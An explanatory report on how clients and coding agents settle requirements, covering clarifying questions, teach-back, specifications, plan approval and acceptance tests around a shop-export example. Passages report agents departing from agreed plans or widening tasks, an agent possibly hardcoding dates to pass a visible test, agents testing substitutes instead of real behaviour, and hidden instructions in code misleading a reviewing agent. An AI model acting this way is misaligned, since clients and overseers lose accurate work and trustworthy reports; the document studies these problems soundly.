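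Asking questions before the work starts won't uncover every requirement. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation's duration. The rest came later, so the agent also needs a way to ask when it finds something unexpected in the code.

### Working out whether a question is worth asking

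A question is worth asking if it is likely to save more time than it takes. Let *p* be the chance that the builder would otherwise get the point wrong, *r* the time needed to put the mistake right, and *c* the time the question takes. If the answer would reliably prevent the mistake, the builder should ask when

*p* × *r* > *c*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the builder has misread a requirement, and correcting the mistake would take three hours. The expected loss is 36 minutes, so a five-minute question is worth asking even if it would prevent the mistake only one time in seven. If the chance is 5% and the rework would take fifteen minutes, the expected loss is 45 seconds, and the builder should make a sensible choice and carry on.

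People find it hard to say whether a risk is 5% or 10%, so it often helps to work out how likely a mistake must be for a question to save time on average. A five-minute question about three hours of work is worth asking if the chance of a mistake is above about 3%. For fifteen minutes of work, the chance has to be above 33%.

With a coding agent, *r* should consist mostly of the client's time. If the client needs ten minutes to explain the problem and check the new file, a five-minute question is worthwhile only when the agent is more likely than not to get the point wrong. When rework takes so little time, there is good reason to ask fewer questions about mistakes the client would spot immediately, such as columns in the wrong order.

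But this assumes that somebody notices the mistake. Let *d* be the chance that they do, and *h* the cost if they don't. The expected loss becomes

*p* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

Take the question that was not worth asking, with its 5% chance of a mistake and fifteen minutes of rework. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the owner notices. Otherwise the accountant files a tax return from the wrong figures, and putting that right takes ten hours. The expected loss is now

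5% × [80% × 15 + 20% × 600] = 6.6 minutes

which is more than the question costs. Almost all of it comes from the mistake that nobody notices. If the owner had a 90% chance of noticing, the loss would fall to about 3.7 minutes and the question would no longer be worth asking.

The inputs are guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the answer when the two sides are close. The calculation is still useful for deciding which doubtful points to raise first. An export that goes by order date looks exactly like one that goes by payment date, so the owner may not notice if the builder chose the wrong one. That is a good reason to ask about the date even if the builder is fairly confident.

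### When there are too many questions

A client who gets too many questions may stop reading them properly. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Those requests differ from questions about requirements, and many may deserve approval, but the figure led Anthropic to worry that users had grown tired of them.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce better software either. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions for a coding agent, rewarding questions that a user could answer and that addressed things affecting success. The model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1, but the agent solved about 37% of the tasks in both cases. In their comparisons, success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions increased. They suggest that irrelevant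 answers distract the agent.

Some questions fail because the user can't answer them. The researchers give the example of asking about the state of a program's cache manager when the person who reported the bug saw only an error message. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer may not help. The questions people could answer tended to be about things they could see, such as what happened on the screen and what they expected instead.

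An agent can also ask fewer questions by looking for answers itself first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code, then asked the user roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six straight away, including some about details it could have found in the code, and learned only slightly more.

Grouping related questions reduces the number of interruptions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how many turns of conversation different models needed to clear up a missing detail, and found a range from about 1.5 for GPT5-Coder to 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. However, an agent could do well on this measure by sending ten questions at once, which few clients would welcome. *SWE-Clar* offers a sensible compromise by instructing the agent to keep to one decision per message, group closely related questions, and avoid a general questionnaire at the start.

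All of these experiments used simulated users, who never get bored or answer carelessly to end the questions. A real shop owner might answer three questions carefully and skim the next seven. For the export, the agent should first look for last year's file in the project, and ask about payment dates and cancelled orders only if that doesn't settle them.

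## Having the reading stated back, written down and inspected

A builder can ask the right question and still misunderstand the answer. To catch this before work starts, the client can ask the builder to explain the request back, or to write it down for other people to check for faults. A coding agent can produce both the explanation and the document in seconds, but people still take as long as ever to read them.

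### Teach-back

In teach-back, the listener explains in their own words what they understood, and the speaker corrects it. *Conversation Theory (Gordon Pask)* describes teach-back as the central method in the work of Pask, a British researcher who thought people learn through conversations that make their knowledge explicit. Engineers later used it in knowledge elicitation, which means getting a specialist's knowledge into a computer program. The engineer taught the subject back to the specialist, who pointed out the mistakes. Krames' *The teach-back method* (2015), a web page from a company that sells patient-education material, traces one of the earliest mentions to a 1987 book on such programs.

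Health workers now use teach-back with patients because asking "Do you understand?" works badly. The Tasmanian Department of Health and Human Services' *Checking understanding* warns that people often say yes when they don't understand, partly because they don't want to take up anyone's time. They may also wrongly believe they understand. Slides by Coleman (2026) cite a review of 28 studies which found that adults in hospital are poor at judging how well they understand their own care. This evidence is about patients, but the pump engineers would also have said yes if asked whether they understood.

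For a software request, the builder says what they will deliver, works through an example, and mentions anything they plan to leave out. The client corrects the explanation, and the builder explains the corrected part again. People are likely to skip that last step, but a builder can misread a correction as easily as the original request.

Repeating the client's words proves very little. An introduction to one of Pask's papers on a personal website, Strix's *Pask — Conversation Theory Primer*, explains that a student who has memorised the right words can give the same answer as one who has grasped the idea. Language models are very good at paraphrase, so the problem is probably worse with a coding agent. Suppose it replies to the shop owner's request with this:

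> You need last month's orders exported so that your accountant can use them. I'll create a clear, well-organised file containing all orders from the previous month.

The owner will agree with every word, but the reply is compatible with all sixteen readings of the request. A better restatement applies the request to the five test orders:

> The file would contain only order A, so the total would be €100. I'd leave out B because the customer cancelled it, C because it falls in March by the shop's clock, and E because the customer placed it in January, although they paid in February. The columns would be date, customer and total, with no separate column for sales tax.

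This reading is wrong, because the accountant wants €500. But an owner who knows that the books go by payment date can see the mistake in the sentence about order E, and may also notice that the tax column is missing. The builder had to decide what to do with each order to write this reply, but could write the first one without making any decisions.

The examples need to come from the doubtful cases. Order A belongs in the file under every reading, so a restatement that mentioned only order A would not have shown the owner a misreading. *SWE-Clar* provides some evidence that this kind of check works with agents. When an agent answered questions about a requirement incorrectly, its code was more likely to fail the tests.

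### Putting the request in writing

A written specification lets people who missed the conversation, such as the accountant, check what the owner and builder agreed. An agent can also reread it at the start of each session. Claudino, Xing and colleagues point out in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) that the specification is the only thing a developer can review before any code exists.

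Ordinary sentences often leave out who does what, and when. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published in 2009, deals with this by giving writers a few fixed sentence forms. Its main parts fit together like this:

While ⟨condition⟩, when ⟨trigger⟩, the ⟨system⟩ shall ⟨response⟩.

The writer can drop the condition or the trigger if it isn't needed. Unwanted events have a form of their own, which begins with "if" and "then". The export might need these two requirements:

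- When the owner requests the monthly export, the shop software shall write last month's orders to a file.
- If an order has no payment date, then the shop software shall list it on a separate page.

The first sentence makes clear that the owner starts the export and the software must produce the file. It also rules out an automatic export on the first of the month, which the original request allowed. The second form encourages the writer to think about exceptions. EARS would also have helped with the requirement that trucks "shall treat the roads before they freeze", because the writer would have had to name the event that sends the trucks out.

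But "last month's orders" is still ambiguous. So is the pump rule, even though it fits the form: "If the water level remains above 100 metres for more than four seconds, then the controller shall shut off the pumps." EARS also doesn't reveal missing requirements, except when an empty slot reminds the writer of one. A document could be written entirely in correct EARS and still leave out the accountant's tax column.

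It is harder to show that better specifications lead to better software. Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications, plans and task lists in 114 public projects that used them to direct coding agents. Projects in the top third spent 11.8% of their commits, or recorded changes, on fixing bugs, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. The top projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so their lower share of fixes may be due to their being larger and better run. Results for bug density were mixed, and Claudino and colleagues treat the association as something to test further.

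*SpecFirst* (2026) more directly compares runs with and without a written specification. In the runs with one, an agent probed to work out how a program should behave, then wrote the specification before another agent began coding. These runs had higher pass rates for every model in the study, which suggests that agents benefit from having the required behaviour written down. But the specifications came from probing, so we can learn little from the result about how well agents write down what a client means.

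### What inspection finds

Michael Fagan introduced formal inspection at IBM in 1976 for designs and code, and other teams later applied it to requirements. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, lists the stages of formal inspection as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and says it takes up to 3% of a project's total effort. Fagan's inspection meeting included a kind of teach-back, in which one participant, usually the programmer who would implement the design, paraphrased it aloud while the others looked for errors.

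*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) reports that readers found more faults in requirements when they used scenarios aimed at specific types of defect than when they used general checklists or read unguided. In the original experiment, published by Porter, Votta and Basili in 1995, 48 graduate students inspected two specifications in teams of three. Students with a checklist did no better than students with no method. Meetings produced no net gain, because the teams forgot or dropped about as many faults as they discovered together.

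Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment in 1997 and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They did confirm the result about meetings.

Perspective-based reading gives each reader a role, usually user, designer or tester, and has them use the document to do some of that person's work. The tester, for example, drafts test cases from the requirements and notes where they can't. Basili and colleagues tried it in 1996 with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers read some documents in their usual way and others from an assigned perspective. Wherever the results differed significantly in statistical terms, perspective-based reading did better. The advantage was greater on general documents than on NASA's own, possibly because the developers already had good habits for familiar material.

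The method assumes that different roles find different faults. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested this in 2000 with 30 students, ten in each role. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, or in which ones. So three testers might do as well as a tester, a designer and a user, at least if all three are students who have just been given their roles. A real accountant reading the export specification would bring knowledge that a student playing an accountant doesn't have.

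Even with the better methods, teams of three found only 18% to 25% of the ambiguities in the experiments by Kamsties and colleagues. A client who has a specification inspected should therefore expect to find some of its faults and miss many. The experiments conflict too much to recommend one reading method over another. It still seems sensible to have each reader produce something, such as a total or a test case, so that there is an answer to compare.

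Agents can inspect documents too. Abdo and Brom studied nine features from their own projects. For each feature, Claude Code wrote a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list. A second agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage, and the user then approved it before the next stage began. In the four projects with surviving reports, the reviewer found at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents on first review, although it had been told to expect to find nothing most of the time. In some re-reviews, it also reported blocking defects in a revised document after reporting none in an earlier review.

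These are counts of what the reviewer reported in the researchers' own projects, with no comparison group. The reviewer checked documents against a list and against each other, so it could flag a plan that contradicted its specification, but if both used order dates, it would find nothing to flag.

### Approving a plan before the agent starts

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent can read the project and propose steps but changes nothing until the user approves. The plan restates the request as a list of actions, so it can reveal a misreading before the agent writes any code. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal and scope at this point, instead of only asking permission for individual actions later.

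In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues tested a plan mode with 24 regular spreadsheet users. In this mode, the agent asked questions, then proposed at most seven one-sentence steps. Each participant did one task in plan mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. Half created a budget and a schedule, and the others chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

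| Average per task | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns of conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Text generated by the model | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

Participants preferred plan mode on most measures, but the finished spreadsheets had similar features and people were about equally satisfied with them. The questions seem to have been more useful than the plan. They prompted 37% of the new requirements that people mentioned in plan mode, while reading the plan prompted 7%. Only 10 of the 24 participants asked for any change to the first plan.

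The other 14 didn't necessarily approve the plan carelessly, because the agent had already asked them what they wanted and the plan may have been fine. The tasks were also matters of taste, without clearly right or wrong results, so the experiment couldn't measure how many serious misreadings people catch by reviewing a plan. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel.

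Other evidence suggests that people check less as they get used to an agent. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes how developers at a software company at first approved every edit and command, then let the agent work alone as their confidence grew. This may be reasonable if the agent has proved reliable. Wu and colleagues also hypothesize that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but they leave this for others to test.

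Length makes the problem worse. A forty-line plan for the export could cover the file format, the folder, the error messages and the tests, with "filter by creation date" on line 23. That line excludes order E, which makes the total €400 too low, but it looks no more important than the others, and an owner who doesn't program may not realise what it leaves out. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) tells users not to approve a plan just because it is long or sounds confident, and to comment on specific weak steps. It might help more if the agent began with the few choices that would change the result and gave an example of each.

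Approval can also permit more than the user intended. According to the handbook, the option a user chooses when approving a plan in Claude Code also sets the session's mode. One option lets the user review each edit, while another lets the agent continue with far fewer interruptions. A user who agrees with the plan but still wants to review each edit has to choose the first.

### Specification-first tools

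Some tools base the whole job on a written specification. GitHub's Spec Kit takes the user through a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes code. Amazon's Kiro separates requirements, design and tasks, and writes the requirements in EARS. In both, the agent usually drafts the documents and the user corrects them.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public projects, almost all added since the start of 2025. Most earlier evidence in favour of tools for spec-driven development came from the people who make them. The researchers, four from Carnegie Mellon University and one from Google, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools. They also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments and the files in 266 active projects.

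Most interviewees said that agents worked more reliably with a specification, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. Drafting the specification with an agent also helped some of them work out what they wanted. One team on Reddit compared this approach with direct prompting. Using a specification typically took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long, and the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

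It is doubtful that anyone reads these specifications carefully. Most interviewees who used the tools but had not built one read only parts of the specifications or had another agent check them. In the public projects, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. People may have discussed the documents elsewhere, but there is little sign of the kind of group inspection Fagan had in mind.

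Agarwal and colleagues warn that having an agent write the specification is risky when the same agent also writes the code and the tests, because all three can then share one misunderstanding. A person decides what the software should do when they read the specification, so if they hand the reading to another agent, no person makes that decision.

The other evaluations don't settle whether the tools work. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) ran 128 trials covering 32 features. Adding checks at each stage of a Spec Kit process raised quality, as rated by a language model, by 0.15 on a five-point scale. This measures the benefit of the extra checks, not of Spec Kit itself. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes 14 engineers in three teams who tried Spec Kit for four months, but presents this as an illustration, not a controlled experiment. Nobody seems to have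 published an independent experiment comparing Spec Kit or Kiro with ordinary prompting on the same tasks.

*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites the software consultant Birgitta Böckeler's observation that an agent may produce different results from one run to the next, even with a precise specification. The paper also describes Kiro as deleting a specification once the feature ships, but Agarwal and colleagues, who read the tool's documentation, report that it keeps one for each feature and updates it. A client who wants a record of what was agreed should therefore keep a separate copy.

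### When the agent departs from the agreed plan

A correct restatement is useful only if the builder follows it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied how developers supervise agents over a whole task. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they supervised the agent.

From this they identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating assets, such as instruction files that the agent will read next time. Developers often moved back and forth between stages, for example by revising the plan several times before the agent started or returning to monitoring after correcting it. "Teaching" here means correcting the agent after a review. The initial teaching had become part of planning, since the plan was also the agent's instructions.

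The researchers then applied these stages to 12,912 comments in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Developers described agents that interpreted an agreed plan differently, changed its criteria, made assumptions nobody intended, or widened the task. One developer watched for an agent that would "change criteria as it goes". Another noticed an agent starting to build on its own earlier assumptions over a long session.

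These accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often. Park and colleagues chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision, which would favour people who had problems to report. They didn't count the agents' departures from the plans or see the plans themselves, so some developers may have blamed an agent for following a vague plan in a way they disliked. One of the 19 developers acknowledged that his own plans can't capture everything he intends, and that the agent fills the gaps by guessing.

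Interviewees in Agarwal and colleagues' study reported the same trouble with specifications. For example, the document might say that a session should expire after 30 minutes, and the agent sets it to 60. Luna did much the same with the rule about malformed data in *SWE-Clar*. Teach-back is still worth doing because it catches misreadings, but someone also has to compare the finished work with what the agent said it would do.

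### Whether people still need to review the code

Monperrus argues that the reviewer should usually be another agent. In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's changes before they become part of the product. The aims are to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. Monperrus claims that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that agents can now meet all four aims faster and at lower cost.

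He also argues against the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person reviews it. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so reviews pile up. Checking properly would take too long, so reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass. He thinks mandatory human review therefore looks safer than it is. He proposes that a separate agent review the work, and that people step in only when that agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

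The paper has no new data, and some of its evidence is indirect. It relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that somebody has already reported, so success there doesn't show that an agent can find unreported ones. Monperrus accepts that if related models write and review the code, they may share blind spots, and he suggests leaving security approval to models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities. He also accepts that hidden instructions in the code could mislead a reviewing agent, and says there is no complete defence against this.

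His description of careless human review fits what one interviewee told Agarwal and colleagues about an agent's changes: "a thousand lines of changes in one operation, I'm not reading it". If people review agents' code that way, little may be lost by having an agent review it instead.

But Monperrus makes an exception for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". He groups these with major design decisions and security-critical code, as a small remainder that still needs human oversight. The exception for requirements is probably much larger, since Liu and colleagues found that users often have to supply requirements an agent couldn't have inferred. The shop owner's export is a routine job, but a reviewing agent that has only the request and the code will have no reason to question €100. It also can't report uncertainty about payment dates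 if it doesn't know that they matter.

Code review wouldn't catch this mistake either, because a programmer who has never spoken to the accountant could read every line of the export and approve it. The accountant can catch it without reading any code, but has to see what the program produces.

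## Settling the meaning with prototypes, examples and acceptance tests

A prototype is an early working version of the software that the accountant can try, to see what it produces, before the export is finished. An example states what the software should do in a particular case. An acceptance test turns examples into a check, agreed with the client, that the delivered software must pass.

### Why a wrong result is easier to spot

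The shop owner has to imagine the file to find the mistake in "the file will contain all orders from the previous month". They will probably imagine the file they want, because they already know which orders they mean, so the sentence looks right. An owner who sees a file with only order A and a total of €100 has much less to imagine. They may remember that another customer paid €400 at the start of February and ask why that order is missing.

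Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of studies of requirements work, give a similar reason for preferring prototypes in some projects. People give stronger feedback on a prototype than on a document because it is more concrete and visual. But a document can also describe results. Berry once asked Lihua Ou, who was writing a drawing program for him, to write the user's manual before the code. She wrote eleven versions, and some revisions were extensive enough to suggest large misunderstandings. The manual took nearly five months instead of the planned two, but coding and testing went so much faster than planned that she still finished in the ten months she had estimated. Berry was an unusually well-prepared client, though, because he had already used prototypes built by earlier students.

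Clients can recognize a wrong result only if they have some idea of what the right one looks like and the mistake is visible. A missing €400 is hard to overlook among five orders, but in a month with 600 orders, an owner might accept a total that is 3% too low.

### Prototyping against specifying

In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) compared the two approaches by having seven student teams write the same program. The program estimated the cost of software projects with COCOMO, a model Boehm had published. The teams of two or three worked for ten weeks in 1982 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Four teams had to present a requirements specification in week 3 and a design specification in week 6. The other three wrote neither document but had to demonstrate a prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave all the teams feedback.

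Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) report the averages below in *Prototyping and Specifying*, where they also describe a later experiment of their own. The researchers rated the finished programs from 0 to 10.

| Average per team | Specifying | Prototyping |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, without comments or blanks | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |
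| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The prototyping teams wrote 39% less code than the specifying teams, in 44% less time. Their output per hour was similar, so they seem to have saved time mainly by building a smaller program. Kwan and Berry report that specifying teams tended to welcome a proposed feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while prototyping teams would add it only if they had time.

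Both approaches had weaknesses. The specifying teams produced programs that were harder to learn and use, and they rushed much of their programming before deadlines. The prototyping teams produced less coherent designs and had to put more effort into fitting the parts together and testing them. Most of the students would rather have maintained a prototyped program, even though they thought the specified ones were better designed.

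Seven teams are too few to rule out other explanations, and the groups weren't well matched. Members of the prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 in the specifying teams, and 18 months with the programming language, compared with 7. The specifying teams were also slightly larger, so the difference in hours shrinks from 44% to about 34% when measured per person.

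A bigger limitation for our purposes is that nobody had a need known only to them that the teams could misread. Boehm's book supplied the formulas, so most of the open questions were about the screens, where a prototype has an obvious advantage. The experiment is therefore better evidence about usability and effort than about whether prototypes expose misreadings.

In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues had two teams at Aalborg University in Denmark build the program again with a mixture of prototypes and specifications. On all four measures, their programs scored higher on average than those built with either approach in the first experiment. But these teams had better tools and fewer other courses, and spent an average of 743 hours on the work. Two of the three people who rated the programs had also supervised the students. The researchers accept that the absolute scores aren't comparable,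 and conclude only that a mixed approach can keep the strengths of both.

Evidence from companies also favours early versions. Kwan and Berry describe a study of 29 products from 17 internet software companies, in which products that got market feedback earlier tended to be of higher quality. In a second study of 29 projects, those with early prototypes tended to have fewer customer-reported defects. Both studies relied on questionnaires, and companies had to recall how complete the software was at each stage, so the numbers are rough.

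### Examples that the client and builder agree on

A prototype shows what the builder understood. Examples can settle some of the same questions earlier, before anyone writes the program. LeSS's *Specification by Example*, part of a guide to software development with several teams, describes a workshop where the builders, the person responsible for the product and other interested people clarify the requirements together. The team then develops the tests and the software at about the same time, and later shows the client a version that passes the tests.

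Fit (Framework for Integrated Test) is a tool for writing such examples as tables, which a client can read without reading the code. Each row gives some inputs and the result the software should produce. Programmers write a little code to connect the table to their program, and Fit then runs each row and colours the result green if it matches or red if it doesn't.

Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2007), in *Talking Tests*, tested whether these tables help people understand requirements. They gave 15 master's students at the University of Trento six requirements for a library system and asked one question about each. Each student got three requirements as text alone and three as text with a Fit table. The researchers planted ambiguities in the text, modelled on some that had caused trouble in a real project. The students could read the tables but not run them.

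They answered 27 of 45 questions correctly with the tables and 8 of 45 with text alone. They took an average of 8 minutes 23 seconds per question with a table and 7 minutes 48 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The benefit varied a lot between questions. In one requirement, the system calculates a member's number by adding the day, month and year of birth and subtracting the number of letters in the name. If somebody already has that number, it subtracts 1. The students had to work out the number for Tino D'Amico, born on 5 April '93. Six of the eight students with the table got it right, and none of the seven without it did. On two of the other questions, the table made practically no difference.

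The right answer for D'Amico was 1991. The researchers mention two ambiguities: whether the year has two digits or four, and whether an apostrophe counts as a letter. With a four-digit year, the date adds up to 2002. If the apostrophe counts, the name has eleven letters and the result is 1991. If it doesn't, the result is 1992, but an earlier member in the same question already has that number, so D'Amico still gets 1991. The question could therefore expose a misreading of the year but not of the apostrophe.

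The experiment probably also overstates how well the tables work, because the researchers knew where the ambiguities were when they prepared the material. A client without that knowledge may fill a table with easy cases.

Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2008), in *The Use of Executable FIT Tables to support Maintenance and Evolution Tasks*, went on to test whether tables lead to better code. Thirteen students fixed errors in two small programs and added features to them, with tables they could run for one program and text alone for the other. The researchers judged the code with separate tests, written by someone who hadn't written the tables. Programs passed about 60% of these tests when the students had tables, and a little over 40% when they didn't. The time taken clearly differed on only one of the eight tasks, which students finished faster with tables. Many students ran out of time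 or gave up before the last task. It's hard to say how much the tables clarified the requirements, since students who could run them also learned whether their code worked.

Later papers mostly agree. In *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues report that the tables improved understanding without much extra effort in two experiments with students in Trento and Turin. In three experiments by Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues, the tables made the code more correct, but how much they helped depended heavily on the developers' experience. Some of these papers may describe the same students, so they probably aren't all independent evidence. In *Comparing Traditional and Web specific FIT Tables*, Marchetto and Ricca (2008) found that the tables didn't significantly help web developers, apparently because the tables for web systems were too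 complicated.

### Turning the export request into a test

The five orders from the shop can become an acceptance test in one sentence:

> Given orders A to E, when the owner requests the export on 10 March, the file must contain orders A and E and no others, with a total of €500.

The other four readings in the earlier table give totals of €100, €300, €150 and €450, so a program that follows any of them fails the test. A program that follows any of the other eleven combinations of the four choices also fails, because only the accountant's reading gives €500.

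The test has to list the orders as well as the total. Orders B and D also add up to €500, so a badly broken program could pass a test that checked only the total.

Even so, the test will miss any misreading that makes no difference to these five orders. Suppose a customer pays €80 for a sixth order, F, on 15 February and gets €30 back on 5 March because one item was faulty. The accountant may want February's file to show €80 and March's to show the refund, or February's to show €50. None of the five orders has a refund, so a program passes however it treats refunds. If order F is added to the test, the accountant has to choose between a February total of €580 and one of €550.

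The test also doesn't check the sales tax column. It doesn't show that the program can handle another month either, since a program that always returned orders A and E would pass. An agent that can see the test might write something nearly as narrow, such as code with February's dates built in. A second test with orders from another month would catch that, and it helps if the agent doesn't see the second test beforehand.

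So a client should choose examples that cover the doubtful points. Each new example should give different results under two plausible readings, and someone who knows the correct result should supply it. Ten more orders like A would make the test longer without catching more misreadings.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Few clients will write tests themselves, but an agent can propose some for them to judge. TiCoder, a research tool from 2024, had users approve generated tests before accepting the code. For the export, the agent might phrase a test as "If a customer orders on 31 January and pays on 2 February, does the order belong in February's file?" The owner or the accountant can answer this without reading any code.

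A coding agent can follow the same procedure without a special tool by drafting the cases, waiting for the answers and then writing the program. This is a form of teach-back and, like other forms, it fails if every case is as easy as order A. The owner also can't correct a case that the agent never proposes, such as the partial refund. *SWE-Clar* used acceptance tests to grade finished software, so its results don't show how much approving tests beforehand would help.

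If the agent writes the tests and nobody checks them, they may repeat its misreading. An agent that takes "last month's orders" to mean orders placed in February will filter by order date and write a test on the five orders with €100 as the expected result. The test will pass. It would still catch a slip such as leaving out the last day of February, but it can't catch the misreading.

We can work out how much a pass should reassure the client. Let *p* be the chance that the builder has misread the request, and let *s* be the chance that the test shares the misreading if there is one. Assume for simplicity that a builder who understood the request always passes. After a pass, the chance of a misreading is

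*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 20%. If the same agent writes the test from the same reading, *s* is 1 and the chance of a mistake is still 20% after the test passes. A fresh session of the same model might make the same mistake nine times out of ten, which would lower the chance only to about 18%. If the test writer would share the mistake one time in four, the chance falls to about 6%. If the accountant supplies the expected total from knowledge of the books, *s* is close to zero. These invented numbers illustrate why the source of the expected result matters more than the number of tests.

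Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, guarded against copied mistakes when they built FeatureLoop, a benchmark for coding agents. For each task, one author wrote the tests and another wrote the reference solution, in separate workspaces. A new test had to fail before the feature was added and pass afterwards. For some tasks, the researchers also tried deliberately faulty programs to see whether the tests caught them. The shop owner could do the same by asking for a version that goes by order date and checking that the €500 test rejects it.

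Using separate authors helps only with mistakes that one makes but not the other. Both authors in FeatureLoop worked from the same description of the required behaviour, so an error in it could have misled them both. Human reviewers therefore also checked the requirements and tests.

### Giving the requirements all at once or step by step

FeatureLoop measures how well an agent copes when a user refines a request after seeing its work. It has 61 tasks based on 34 existing software projects. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to adjust when someone drags a shape.

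Feng and colleagues used Claude Code to run twelve models on every task in three ways. In the first, the agent received the complete requirements and had one session to meet them. In the second, the user revealed the requirements gradually while the agent kept working on the same code. In the third, the user also reported failures, and the agent had up to two chances to correct them at each stage. A task counted as a success only if everything requested worked at the end and nothing that worked before was broken.

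| Tasks completed | All requirements at the start | Gradual requests | Gradual requests with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |

The agents with complete requirements had only one turn, while the others got a new turn with each request. The others may have done better simply because they had more opportunities to work on the code. Before each later request, the evaluator also checked the program and left out anything that already worked, so the agent could tell from the request what was still missing. The first two columns therefore don't show that a client should hold requirements back. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to give agents the complete requirements and the same number of turns.

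The result also seems to conflict with *SWE-Clar*, in which agents did worse when they alternated between asking questions and coding. But those agents had to think of the questions, while FeatureLoop's simulated user supplied every requirement without being asked. Gradual requests are much less risky when the person making them already knows all the requirements.

Real clients often don't state every requirement at the start. Of the 147 groups of requirements that came after the first request, 85 depended on information or discoveries that weren't available earlier in the conversation. Agents met requirements of this kind on the first attempt 77.3% of the time. They can often handle a late requirement, then, but they may break something else when they make the change. Of the requirements that had passed and that the researchers rechecked at a later stage, 11.4% failed. The owner should therefore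 run the €500 test again after the agent adds refunds.

Correction helped, but less reliably than the third column suggests. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first were fully right after the permitted corrections. When an agent fixed the requirement it had been told about, another stated requirement still went unmet in 20.9% of cases. Runs with correction used 47.2% more tokens on average.

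The benchmark's user reported failures found by running the tests, whereas the shop owner can report only what they notice. If €100 looks plausible to them, they won't correct it.

Agents didn't make up for this with their own checks. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's test while the live service kept using the old behaviour. For the export, the equivalent would be to test the code that selects orders but never press the export button and open the file. A client can ask an agent to press the button, open the file and show the result.

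### Judging several cheap drafts

In the 1982 experiment, the teams had until the middle of a ten-week course to produce a prototype. A coding agent may produce a draft of the export in minutes, so there is less reason to perfect the description first. The owner can also ask for several versions and compare them.

FeatureLoop's results give some idea of how much this could help. Four of the models each completed 43 of the 61 tasks, but not the same 43, so together they completed 51. A client with a draft from each of the four would therefore have had at least one correct version for eight more tasks than a client with drafts from only one. But the benchmark's tests identified the correct versions, and a client without such tests would have to tell them apart from the incorrect ones.

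Mathiassen and colleagues argue that experimenting to reduce uncertainty always adds complexity, because it creates more information to analyse. With agents, the client has to do that analysis. If the client needs ten minutes to check one export properly, four exports take forty, however quickly the agent made them.

The owner can save much of that time by comparing results before reading anything else. If every draft runs on the same five orders, drafts that produce the same file can count as one, and the owner need only check the orders where the remaining drafts differ. It also helps to ask for drafts based on different readings of the request, such as one by order date and one by payment date. Otherwise the agent may produce four layouts of the same €100 file.

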